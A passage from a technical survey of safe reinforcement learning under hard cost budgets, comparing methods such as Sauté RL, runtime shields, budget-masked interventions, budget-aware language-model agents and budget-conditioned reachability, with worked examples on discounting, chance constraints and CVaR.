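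Sauté TRPO was the only method whose 99th percentile stayed within the budget on both tasks, and its return was slightly lower than the others'. Some of its runs still exceeded the budget. In a version of the navigation task with a simulated car, its mean cost was 0.22, although 99 per cent of runs had zero cost. The remaining 1 per cent must therefore have averaged about 22, which is above the budget of roughly 20. Sootla and colleagues also report a few such outliers in their separate tests.

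Sootla and colleagues always put the hazard in the same place in these navigation tasks, to avoid layouts that no policy could solve safely. The fixed position may partly explain why the approach did much better here than in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, where layouts were random and training with the budget in the state failed.

Without the remaining budget as an input, the double-pendulum policy became too cautious. It left much of its budget unused and did its task worse. Removing this input made little difference on the simpler pendulum, where every run started from almost the same position and so had used a similar amount of its budget by any given step.

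A policy that takes the budget as an input can also serve several budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained policies on random budgets between 5 and 100 and tested them at 40 and 80. In these tests, they were safer than policies trained only at 60, which had outlying costs in some runs.

### A discounted budget can last forever

The division by $\gamma$ in the update can make the guarantee much weaker than it looks. Suppose an agent has a budget of 25, incurs a cost of 0.25 at every step, and uses $\gamma=0.99$. After the first step, its remaining budget is

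$$z_1=\frac{25-0.25}{0.99}=25.$$

The tracked budget returns to its starting value after this step and every later one. The discounted costs of an endless run add up to $0.25/(1-0.99)=25$, which exactly equals the budget. But over 1,000 steps the undiscounted costs add up to 250, ten times the budget.

The difference is even larger when the cost comes late in the run. If the discounted cost of a run of $T$ steps is at most $B$, its undiscounted total can be as high as $B/\gamma^{T-1}$. For $B=25$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that is about 68 for 100 steps and about 573,000 for 1,000 steps. A discounted budget may be an acceptable substitute in short runs, but not in long ones.

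Sootla and colleagues define their problem with a discount factor below 1 but set it to 1 in all their Sauté experiments, so the costs they tracked were undiscounted totals. A limit on fuel, damage or dose should also use a discount factor of 1.

### Starting with a smaller budget

In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues introduce Simmer, a method meant to reduce overruns during training. They noticed that training with a lower budget usually produced a smaller burst of early violations, so Simmer starts with a strict budget and raises it towards the true one.

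One version adjusts the budget much as a thermostat adjusts heating. Let $e_k$ be the planned budget for round $k$ of training minus the cost observed in that round. The next budget is

$$d_{k+1}=d_k+\mathrm{clip}\Big(K_p\,e_k+K_i\sum_{i\le k}e_i\Big),$$

where the constants $K_p$ and $K_i$ set how strongly the budget responds to the latest error and to accumulated errors, and "clip" limits the size of each change. The budget rises when costs are below plan and falls when they are above it. The other version uses Q-learning to decide whether to raise, keep or lower the budget.

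Both versions reduced the number of overruns on the simpler pendulum task, but only after an initial burst that Sootla and colleagues consider inevitable without further assumptions about the environment. They also list the lack of a provable guarantee as a limitation of Simmer.

They tested a simpler schedule on six Safety Gym navigation tasks, raising the average-cost limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Costs during training were 22 to 30 per cent lower than without the schedule. On PointGoal1, the agent's cost per 1,000 steps was 17.7 with the schedule and 25.1 without it. The four scheduled limits average 17.5, so the reduction is about what the lower limits alone would produce. The final policy's reward was slightly lower, at 25.2 compared with 26.2.

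### Spreading the budget over the remaining steps

A designer can check each proposed action against the budget before the agent takes it, and block or replace any that fails. The guarantee then depends on the check rather than on how well the policy was trained.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides the remaining budget $b_t$ equally among the remaining steps. In a run of $T$ steps, the agent may take an action only if

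$$c(s_t,a_t)\le\frac{b_t}{T-t}.$$

If an action's cost exceeds the limit, a fallback action replaces it. In the driving tasks that Tomashevskiy studies, the limit also becomes stricter when traffic is dense or changing quickly.

His proof that the total stays within the budget assumes that the step limits add up to at most the budget, which isn't always true. With a budget of 10 and two steps, an agent that uses none of the budget in the first step has limits of 5 and then 10, which add up to 15. The proof doesn't need the assumption. Each limit is the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left, which is at least one, so no permitted action can exceed the remaining budget.

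The guarantee covers every run, but only if the agent has an accurate estimate of an action's cost before acting and some action always meets the limit. Tomashevskiy assumes the second condition, which the worst-case recursion is meant to establish. With a budget of 5 and two steps, the delivery robot's first limit is 2.5. The check therefore blocks the safe long road, which costs 4, and permits the shortcut, which costs 1 but can end in the mud.

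In four simulated driving environments, the check reduced the average collision rate of a trained policy from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent. The experiments measured collisions, near misses and distances to other vehicles, so they do not directly test whether total cost stayed within the budget. The detailed results also appear to contain errors. For the merging task, the unshielded policy's collision rates of 0.1231 and 0.1992 reappear as minimum distances of 12.31 and 19.92. The exact size of the improvement is therefore uncertain.

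### Predicting the cost of the rest of the run

A longer-range check compares the remaining budget with a prediction of all future costs. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to agents that adapt to a new task from recent experience, without retraining. Several networks predict the cost of taking an action and then finishing the run, and the check uses the highest prediction, $\hat Q(s,a)$.

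By default, an action that appears too expensive only becomes less likely. The check multiplies its probability by

$$\exp\big(-\max(\hat Q(s,a)-b,\,0)\big)$$

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. An action predicted to exceed the budget by 1 keeps 37 per cent of its original weight, and one predicted to exceed it by 5 keeps 0.7 per cent. The agent may therefore still choose it. A stricter version excludes such actions, but if every candidate appears too expensive, it takes the one with the lowest prediction.

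Kwon and colleagues limit the average cost over runs. They prove that an action's safety margin, $b-\hat Q(s,a)$, carries over to the next step except for losses due to prediction errors. This does not guarantee that every run stays within budget, because the errors can be large even if the networks predict average costs perfectly. For example, the shortcut has an expected cost of 1.08, so a robot with a budget of 5 has a margin of 3.92. If the robot lands in the mud, it has 4 units left and needs 8, so its margin falls to −4. The theorem still holds because its error terms account for this loss of 7.92. Kwon and colleagues state that their analysis does not certify the safety of the agent as a whole.

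The check worked well at lowering average costs in most of Kwon and colleagues' five test environments. In one with a simulated four-legged robot, it cut the mean cost from 1.34 to 0.34 and raised the return from 248 to 324. In HalfCheetah, it cut the mean cost from 1.84 to 0.35, but the return fell from 253 to 154. When they varied the budget, average costs exceeded it only when it was close to zero.

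### Masks when doing nothing is free

The one-step check allows an action if its largest possible cost fits within the remaining budget. Its guarantee is much firmer when a free action is always available. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (Mguni, Yang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) applies the check to agents that may intervene only a limited number of times. Its method, MINT, masks every intervention that costs more than the remaining budget, so the policy cannot select it. Not intervening is free, so the agent always has a permitted action.

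Neural-network methods that track the budget provably keep each run within it with probability one, including runs during training. This guarantee holds no matter how inaccurate the networks are. It requires only knowing in advance how much of the budget an action will use, which is easy when the budget limits the number of interventions.

The mask doesn't help the agent use its budget well. In a running task with two kinds of control, an ordinary policy applied both at every step and so exhausted a budget of 50 interventions in 25 steps. MINT chose one kind at a time, so the same budget lasted 50 steps. Its mean return was 14.8, compared with 7.8 for the ordinary policy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

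Staying within a budget on interventions also doesn't guarantee the outcome the interventions are meant to achieve. Mguni and colleagues also tested MINT on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, with a budget of 40 insulin interventions over 24 hours. In this task, giving no insulin uses none of the budget but harms the patient. MINT kept blood glucose in the target range 90.9 per cent of the time. Two methods that discouraged interventions through a cost signal did so only 11 to 12 per cent of the time, because they gave too little insulin.

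Whether glucose falls dangerously low depends on how the body responds later, so the mask cannot rule it out. Mguni and colleagues add a separate shield that simulates a few steps ahead and rejects actions that lead to low glucose in the simulation. Glucose never fell below the target range with any method they tested, but every method used this shield, and the tests covered only one virtual patient and one meal plan.

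None of these checks on its own would keep the delivery robot out of the mud. With a budget of 5 and two steps, they treat the two routes as follows, compared with the worst-case recursion:

| An action is allowed if | Shortcut | Long road |
|---|---|---|
| its next cost is at most the budget per remaining step, 2.5 | Allowed, 1 | Blocked, 4 |
| its expected cost to the end is at most 5 | Allowed, 1.08 | Allowed, 4 |
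| its largest possible next cost is at most 5 | Allowed, 1 | Allowed, 4 |
| its minimal budget is at most 5 | Blocked, 9 | Allowed, 4 |

The mask fails here only because its assumption does: the robot in the mud has no free action.

### Language-model agents with a spending limit

A hard limit is especially easy to enforce on computer resources, because stopping a program uses no more of them. A language-model agent works through a task in turns, writing text and calling software tools. Its budget may cover turns, tool calls or tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). The software that runs the agent can count each of these and stop the run at the limit. This keeps every run within budget, even if the agent has learned nothing about budgets. However, an agent stopped partway through a task may not have produced anything useful.

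*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* compares eleven training objectives that might teach an agent to finish within a budget. The agents, based on Qwen3.5 models, wrote code to carry out everyday requests in simulated apps and solved puzzles in a grid world. Before this training, the larger model completed only 37 per cent of the app tasks within a limit of 36 turns, even though every prompt included the remaining budget.

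Two of the objectives, Gate and Gate-Neg, show the effect of a finite penalty clearly. Both give a reward of 1 for success within the budget and 0 for failure within it, but an overrun earns 0 under Gate and −1 under Gate-Neg. Suppose an agent can give up now, or continue with a 0.3 chance of success within the budget and a 0.7 chance of an overrun. Continuing is worth 0.3 under Gate, so the agent should continue. Under Gate-Neg it is worth $0.3-0.7=-0.4$, so the agent should give up. If the probabilities were reversed, continuing would be worthwhile under both, despite a 30 per cent chance of an overrun.

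The results fit this calculation. Without the cut-off, agents trained with Gate-Neg generally stayed within budget most often, though no objective produced agents that always did. With the cut-off, agents trained with Gate-Neg solved fewer tasks than those trained with Gate. Averaged over all budgets, their success rate was 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method for each budget, compared with 3.3 points for Gate.

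Training with the better objectives improved how agents used a tight budget. These agents made about 1.9 tool calls per turn when limited to 10 turns, and about 1.5 or 1.6 when limited to 32. Agents trained only on task success made about one call per turn regardless of the limit.

Cutting runs off during training left agents 7.6 points below the best method, more than twice the gap for Gate, which lets a run continue past its budget but gives it no reward. Overspending in training only uses more computing time here, but for a robot it could mean a crash.

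### A guarantee for the text itself?

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea behind Sauté RL to limit harmful text. Each response is a run, each token is an action, and a separate model assigns costs to harmful content as the response grows. The method, InferenceGuard, tracks the remaining budget and steers the choice of tokens without retraining the language model.

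Generating text within a budget is easier than controlling a robot in one way. The next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, so nothing outside the agent's control is random. The worst-case recursion therefore doesn't need a maximum over outcomes, and a safe response exists whenever some sequence of tokens stays within the budget.

Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy with an infinite penalty and a finite expected cost is safe "almost surely". They describe this as a probability "approaching one", but the term means a probability of exactly one. The algorithm they tested does not meet the theorem's conditions. It samples several continuations from the language model, and a small network trained on earlier responses predicts which will end within the budget. Continuations predicted to exceed it receive a finite penalty, and the search continues from those with the best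 scores. If every continuation appears unsafe, they all receive the same penalty, so the scores cannot be used to identify a safe one.

With a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04 per cent of responses within the budget for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training. For Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, every test response was within the budget. These were the highest rates among the methods that Ji and colleagues compared, but the Alpaca result shows that the theorem's guarantee does not hold for the algorithm. Ji and colleagues leave prompts designed to defeat safety measures to future work.

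A simpler rule would enforce the budget in every run by scoring each finished response before the user sees it and replacing any that is over budget with a fixed refusal known to be under it. But this would guarantee only that the scores stay within budget. A neural network assigns the scores, and if it gave a harmful response a score within budget, the user would still see that response.

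## What does the guarantee cost, and what do weaker guarantees offer?

An exact plan within a hard budget can earn much less reward than a plan that only keeps the average cost within budget. Part of the loss comes from ignoring how likely an overrun is, so a one-in-a-million chance of mud rules out the shortcut just as an even chance does. The loss also depends on how long the task is, how the noise behaves and whether the agent can stop.

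### How bad outcomes add up

Suppose an agent works for 100 steps. Each step earns 1 and, with probability 0.01, causes one unit of damage. The total damage is 1 on average, but any step could cause some. If the agent cannot stop early, a hard budget therefore has to cover 100 units, although the probability of that total is $0.01^{100}=10^{-200}$. If the steps are independent, much smaller budgets are almost always enough:

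| Budget | Runs that exceed it |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 54 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 8 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 100 | None |

The gap between typical damage and the hard budget widens as runs get longer. Over 10,000 steps the damage averages 100, and fewer than one run in a million exceeds 160, but the hard budget is 10,000. The worst-case recursion doesn't account for the tendency of good and bad luck to even out over a long run.

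Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so it may leave no feasible policy. A designer can instead plan for disturbances up to a chosen size, such as gusts of wind up to a certain strength. The guarantee then covers only runs in which no gust exceeds that strength. With one independent gust per step and 1,000 steps per run, about 6 per cent of runs contain a gust of more than four standard deviations, and about one in 500,000 contains a gust of more than six.

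The parcel example showed that the best reward within a hard budget can drop sharply when a cost rises slightly. McMahan and Zhu prove that a slight change in the budget can have the same effect, but small changes in the task's rewards cannot. In their example, one action gives a reward of $x$ and costs exactly the budget, $B$, while another has no reward or cost. If the budget falls by 1 per cent, the best reward falls from $x$ to zero. Under an average limit, the agent could still take the rewarding action in 99 per cent of its runs, so its average reward would fall by only 1 per cent. Before fixing a budget, a designer can check for such jumps by calculating the best reward for slightly larger and smaller budgets.

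### When the agent can stop

A hard budget reserves enough for the worst case, but whatever the agent doesn't use stays available. In the damage example, using what is left can prevent almost all of the lost work. If the budget is 5 and the agent can stop at any time without penalty, it works until it has suffered five units of damage. This happens before the last step in about one run in 300, and on average the agent loses 0.06 of its 100 steps of work.

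The loss grows as stopping becomes harder:

| With a budget of 5, the agent | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| can stop at any time for free | 99.94 |
| has to return over three steps, each of which may cause a unit of damage | 89.8 |
| has to fix the number of steps in advance | 5 |
| cannot stop before step 100 | No feasible policy |

In the second row, the agent has to keep three units for the way back, so it turns round after two units of damage. In the third row, it has to assume that every step will cause damage. The probabilities and the budget are the same in every row, so how much the agent gives up for a guarantee depends heavily on how late it can still change its plan.

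### Losses from the guarantee and from the algorithm

Experiments with trained policies rarely measure this price directly. If $V_{\text{avg}}$ is the best reward under an average limit, $V_{\text{hard}}$ the best under a hard budget of the same size, and $V$ the reward of a trained policy that respects the hard budget, then

$$V_{\text{avg}}-V=(V_{\text{avg}}-V_{\text{hard}})+(V_{\text{hard}}-V).$$

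The first bracket is the reward lost to the guarantee, and the second is the reward lost by the learning algorithm. At the depot with a budget of 4, the robot could earn 10 under the average limit and 5 under the hard one. If a trained network earned 3, it would fall 7 short of the 10 possible under the average limit, with 5 of that due to the guarantee and 2 to the training.

In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) test agents that must reach a goal, avoid unsafe regions and use as little energy or effort as possible, so nearly every step has a cost. They compare their own method, RAPCPO, with several others, including Sauté, which tracks a hard budget, CPPO, which limits CVaR, and RESPO, which limits expected cost. Sauté and CPPO became overly conservative and often failed to reach the goal, even in tasks without random disturbances.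 Pan and colleagues suggest that strict limits work well when only a few states have a cost, such as those in dangerous regions, but badly when every state does.

They report mean costs for successful runs, failed runs and all runs together, which makes it possible to calculate the share of runs that succeeded. The table gives the mean cost of all runs, followed by that share:

| Task | RAPCPO | RESPO | CPPO | Sauté |
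|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 62, 79% | 133, 80% | 97, 45% | 74, 39% |
| FixedWing | 37, 89% | 78, 92% | 51, 45% | 44, 36% |
| Safety Hopper | 43, 91% | 73, 95% | 69, 52% | 57, 43% |
| Safety HalfCheetah | 43, 78% | 82, 84% | 57, 37% | 51, 35% |

These results are weak evidence of how much a hard budget reduces performance, because Pan and colleagues set the budget for the other methods to the average cost that RAPCPO had achieved. Sauté had to stay within that figure in every run, while RAPCPO had to meet it only on average. Suppose half the starting positions are near the goal and need 40 units, while the other half are far away and need 80. With an average limit of 60, the agent can finish every run, but with a hard budget of 60 it can finish only the runs that start near the goal, however well it has learned.

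Sauté also seems to have missed its own target. Its mean cost was higher than RAPCPO's in all four tasks, so if the budget was close to RAPCPO's mean, many of Sauté's runs must have exceeded it. This suggests that the algorithm itself hurts performance. Once a run is over budget, the penalty is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to finish the task, and an unfinished run keeps adding cost until time runs out. RESPO completed far more runs, but its cost was about twice RAPCPO's in most tasks, so it did not meet the limit either.

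When the agent can avoid costs, the guarantee can reduce return only slightly. In the navigation task with a fixed hazard, Sauté TRPO's return was only 4 per cent lower than that of TRPO without a constraint.

### Allowing some overruns

The usual alternatives accept some overruns in return for a smaller budget. Their differences show up when a rare, very high-cost accident is added to the small risks. In the table, the agent works for all 100 steps. The last column adds an accident that happens in one run in 100,000 and has a cost of 10,000.

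| Limit | Budget needed | Budget needed with the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1.1 |
| Chance constraint, 1 per cent of runs | 4 | 4 |
| CVaR, worst hundredth of runs | 4.4 | 14.4 |
| Hard budget | 100 | 10,100 |

The accident does not affect the chance constraint, because it occurs in far fewer than the permitted 1 per cent of runs. CVaR rises by 10, because runs with the accident make up a thousandth of the worst 1 per cent. A CVaR limit is also stricter than a chance constraint at the same percentage, because if the mean cost of the worst 1 per cent of runs is within the budget, at most 1 per cent of runs can exceed it.

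CVaR is harder to estimate than the average. Out of 1,000 test runs, only ten are in the worst 1%, and an accident with a probability of one in 100,000 will probably not be among them. The measured CVaR would then be about 4.4 instead of the true 14.4, and the error would be undetectable from the data.

Under a chance constraint, cost can rise most steeply as the required probability approaches 1. RAPCPO has a setting $p$ for the probability of reaching the goal safely, and Pan and colleagues varied it in the Safety Hopper task, with 10 per cent noise in the agent's actions. At $p=0$ the agent hardly moved. Between 0.1 and 0.7 it usually reached the goal at a moderate extra cost. Between 0.8 and 1 the cost rose sharply while the success rate barely improved. These results are evidence about one algorithm rather than the best possible trade-off, because $p$ only guides training and RAPCPO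 does not guarantee that the agent will reach the goal safely with that probability.

Provable bounds on a probability can also be too conservative. Pan and colleagues calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely, which shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ for every step before the agent arrives. If a policy always arrives safely after 200 steps, the true probability is 1, but the bound is $0.99^{200}\approx 0.13$ with $\gamma=0.99$ and about 0.82 with the value they used, 0.999. To correct this, RAPCPO divides the bound by an estimate of the shrinkage. The result is more useful during training but is no longer a guaranteed bound.

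### A limit on ever being unsafe, tested on robots

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the probability that a robot is ever unsafe during a run of $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the robot is safe at every step})\ge 1-\delta.$$

If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, this is a chance constraint with a budget of zero. A robot may therefore be unsafe in a fraction $\delta$ of its runs, and the constraint doesn't limit how long it stays unsafe in those runs.

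Training directly on this constraint tended to stall, perhaps because each run provides only a single yes or no. Mestres and colleagues instead limited the expected number of unsafe steps, $\mathbb{E}(U)$, to $\delta$. Without discounting, this is enough, because

$$\mathbb{P}(U\ge 1)\le\mathbb{E}(U)\le\delta.$$

The replacement can be much stricter than the original. If a robot that becomes unsafe stays unsafe for 50 steps on average, limiting the expected number of unsafe steps per run to 0.05 allows only one unsafe run in 1,000, rather than one in 20.

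Discounting instead weakens the guarantee, because unsafe steps late in a run count for less. Mestres and colleagues found that it improved training, but calculate that for 500 steps and $\gamma=0.999$, the probability of an unsafe run can be up to $1.3\,\delta$. With $\gamma=0.99$ the limit rises to $30\,\delta$, which is above 1 for $\delta=0.05$ and so guarantees nothing.

They also prove that, with high probability, violations of the constraint stay small throughout training if the first policy is safe. The size of the permitted violation depends on systematic errors in the learner's estimates and on the number of runs $N$ behind each update. For a network with $d$ adjustable weights, the proof needs at least

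$$N=\frac{2d\tilde B^2\log(4d/\bar\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

runs per update, where $\tilde B$ bounds each component of the estimated gradient, $\epsilon$ is the sampling error and $\bar\delta$ the probability of failure in one update. With 100,000 weights, $\tilde B=1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\bar\delta$ at one in a million, that is about 53 billion runs. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet this condition and that they lack tight bounds on the systematic errors.

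The experiments are still useful evidence about the training method. In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot learned to walk, squat and crawl within limits on its posture, such as keeping its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground while squatting. It violated these limits in far fewer runs than a robot trained with ordinary PPO. In the squatting task, the method was safer than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Ordinary PPO with a penalty for unsafe states did about as well, but only when the penalty had the right weight, which differed between tasks.

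The policies then worked on real hardware without further training. A small Crazyflie drone flew between targets and avoided two approaching obstacles. These demonstrations are too few to estimate how often a run would become unsafe.

### A budget that grows after bad luck

Budget-conditioned reachability, the method Brahmanage and Kumar propose in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, tracks a budget and blocks unsafe actions but limits only the average cost. It learns entirely from recorded runs. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the smallest expected future cost, discounted by $\gamma$ per step, that any policy can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Let $V(s)$ be the smallest $Q(s,a)$ over all actions. The agent may take action $a$ only if $Q(s,a)\le\delta$, where $\delta$ is its current budget.

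If nothing is random, the agent can simply subtract each cost $c$ from the budget. In that case $Q(s,a)=c+\gamma V(s')$, so after any permitted action

$$V(s')=\frac{Q(s,a)-c}{\gamma}\le\frac{\delta-c}{\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is the new budget, so the next state always has a permitted action.

With random outcomes, $Q(s,a)$ includes only the average of $V(s')$, and the actual next state may require more than that average. If the delivery robot's shortcut leads to mud half the time, the shortcut's expected cost is 5, so a robot with a budget of 5 may take it. But if it ends up in the mud, it has 4 units left and needs 8 to get out. The average cost can also exceed the budget, even if the robot always takes the cheapest way out of the mud. If it spends its remaining 4 units on something rewarding whenever it misses the mud, half its runs cost 5 and half cost 9, for a mean of 7.

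Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use what they call soft budget-tracking:

$$\delta'=V(s')+\frac{\delta-Q(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The difference $\delta-Q(s,a)$ is the slack, the part of the budget that this action does not need. The new budget is the least expected cost from the next state plus that slack. Without discounting, the shortcut leaves no slack, so the agent gets a budget of 8 in the mud and 0 elsewhere. Half its runs cost 9 and half cost 1, so the mean is exactly 5.

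Under a hard budget, an accident reduces the cost the agent may still incur. Here the budget instead rises from 5 to 8, and the low cost of the lucky runs offsets the increase.

The proof has two steps. A permitted action has $Q(s,a)\le\delta$, so $\delta'\ge V(s')$ and the next state has a permitted action too. The second step shows by induction that the expected cost over any number of steps is at most $\delta$. For one step this holds because $c\le Q(s,a)\le\delta$. If it holds for $h$ steps from every next state, the expected cost over $h+1$ steps is at most

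$$c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}(\delta')=c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big(V(s')\big)+\delta-Q(s,a)=\delta,$$

because $Q(s,a)=c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}(V(s'))$. Letting $h$ grow covers the whole run. Since the calculation averages the new budget over next states, it bounds only the average cost. The run that costs 9 is fully consistent with it.

If the starting state is random, the agent begins with a budget of $\delta_0=V(s_0)+\delta_{\text{init}}-\mathbb{E}(V(s_0))$. This budget is larger for starting states that require more, and its average is the overall limit $\delta_{\text{init}}$.

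The rule can also be stricter than an average limit requires, as Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge. Every next state gets the same slack, even if it is useful in only one of them. Suppose a fair coin flip sends the agent either to a site where it can earn 10 at a cost of 2 or to a site with nothing to earn. Under an average limit of 1, the agent could work whenever it reaches the first site and earn 5 on average. Soft tracking gives it a budget of 1 at each site, so it earns nothing. McMahan's planning method avoids this by choosing a separate budget for each next state.

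Brahmanage and Kumar propose handling several costs by testing each one separately and permitting only actions that pass every test. This can leave the agent without a permitted action. Suppose an agent has two batteries, each with a budget of zero, and only two actions: one uses a unit from the first battery, and the other uses a unit from the second. The agent could spare either battery on its own, but each battery's test rules out one of the two actions.

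### Results of budget-conditioned reachability

In a small grid world, Brahmanage and Kumar compared their method with the best possible policy under the average limit, calculated by linear programming. Both stayed within the limit. Their method earned slightly less reward when the agent's moves were very unreliable, and the gap closed as the moves became more reliable. Because the model was known, this comparison isolates the reward lost to the update rule.

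They then trained policies on recorded data for 38 standard tasks. The mean cost was within the budget in all 38, and the method beat every competing method in 16. In the 21 Safety Gym tasks, it used 57 per cent of the budget on average and earned a normalised reward of 0.38. CDT, a competing method, earned 0.54 but exceeded the budget by 6 per cent. In nine driving tasks, the method earned 0.69 using 81 per cent of the budget, while LSPC, another competing method, earned 0.74 using 124 per cent.

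Those results do not show that the soft update was necessary. In the Safety Gym tasks, Brahmanage and Kumar also tried subtracting the actual costs, which their theory supports only when there is no randomness. The mean cost again stayed within the budget in all 21 tasks, averaging 65 per cent of it, and the reward was 0.36. Perhaps the tasks have too little randomness, or the policies leave too much of the budget unused, for the choice of update to matter.

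Individual results varied widely. On PointButton1, the mean cost was 0.79 times the budget, with a standard deviation of 2.10. Costs cannot be negative, so a spread this large means at least one result was more than five times the budget.

In a test using two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, an agent trained under an average limit had to follow a captain's route without coming within 555 metres of another vessel. It came that close in 26 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for the captains, and reached its destination 88 per cent of the time. A competing method cut close encounters to 11 per cent but never reached the destination.

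### Should very rare events count?

McMahan and Zhu argue that a policy's average or probable safety is no comfort to someone harmed when a run goes wrong. On this view, an irreversible catastrophe should not become acceptable because it is unlikely. A designer who sees a thousand runs also views a 1 per cent tolerance differently from a patient who has only one.

The objection to hard budgets is that almost every useful action has some chance of disaster, so a budget of zero deaths would forbid driving. In the 100-step example, an event with a probability of $10^{-200}$ sets the budget, and raising it from 8 to 100 protects only about one more run in a million. If the budget must stay at 8, the agent gives up all its reward to protect that one run in a million.

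But those tiny probabilities depend on the assumption that damage at one step doesn't make further damage more likely. Suppose instead that one robot in 100 has a loose wheel that causes damage at every step, and the others never suffer any. Each step still causes damage with probability 0.01, and the mean total is still 1. But now one run in 100 accumulates 100 units of damage, exceeding budgets of both 5 and 8. The hard budget is 100 under either assumption. It also holds if an attacker chooses when things go wrong, which past frequencies cannot predict.

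The list of possible outcomes is an assumption as well. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a run contains an outcome missing from the list. A policy that never exceeds the budget on the listed outcomes guarantees only

$$\mathbb{P}(C>B)\le\varepsilon.$$

In practice, a hard budget is a chance constraint with an unstated tolerance $\varepsilon$, because the designer leaves some events, such as meteorite strikes, off the list as too rare to count. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 1,000, giving up reward to exclude a listed event with a probability of one in a billion hardly improves safety.

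A chance constraint has this problem too. If its probabilities come from the same incomplete model, the true chance of an overrun can be as high as $\delta+\varepsilon$, plus any error in the probabilities. Physical limits can also make a list of outcomes much more reliable than an estimate of their frequencies. For example, a pump that can deliver at most 2 millilitres a minute will not deliver more than 20 in ten minutes if it works properly.

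Moderate tolerances have the advantage that testing can support them. If more than 1 per cent of runs exceeded the budget, the chance of 300 independent test runs all staying within it would be less than 5 per cent. For a tolerance of one in a million, the same test needs about three million runs. A guarantee with a very small $\delta$ therefore depends on the model almost as much as a hard budget does.

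The case for a hard budget is strongest where stopping does little harm and physical limits are known, because the guarantee is then credible and sacrifices little reward. In the 100-step example, an agent that can stop harmlessly gives up 0.06 per cent of its reward, which hardly seems worth recovering by accepting overruns. The choice is much harder for an aircraft in flight or a patient halfway through treatment, where stopping may itself be dangerous. In such cases, a probabilistic limit may be the only kind that any policy can meet, even though an overrun could be fatal.
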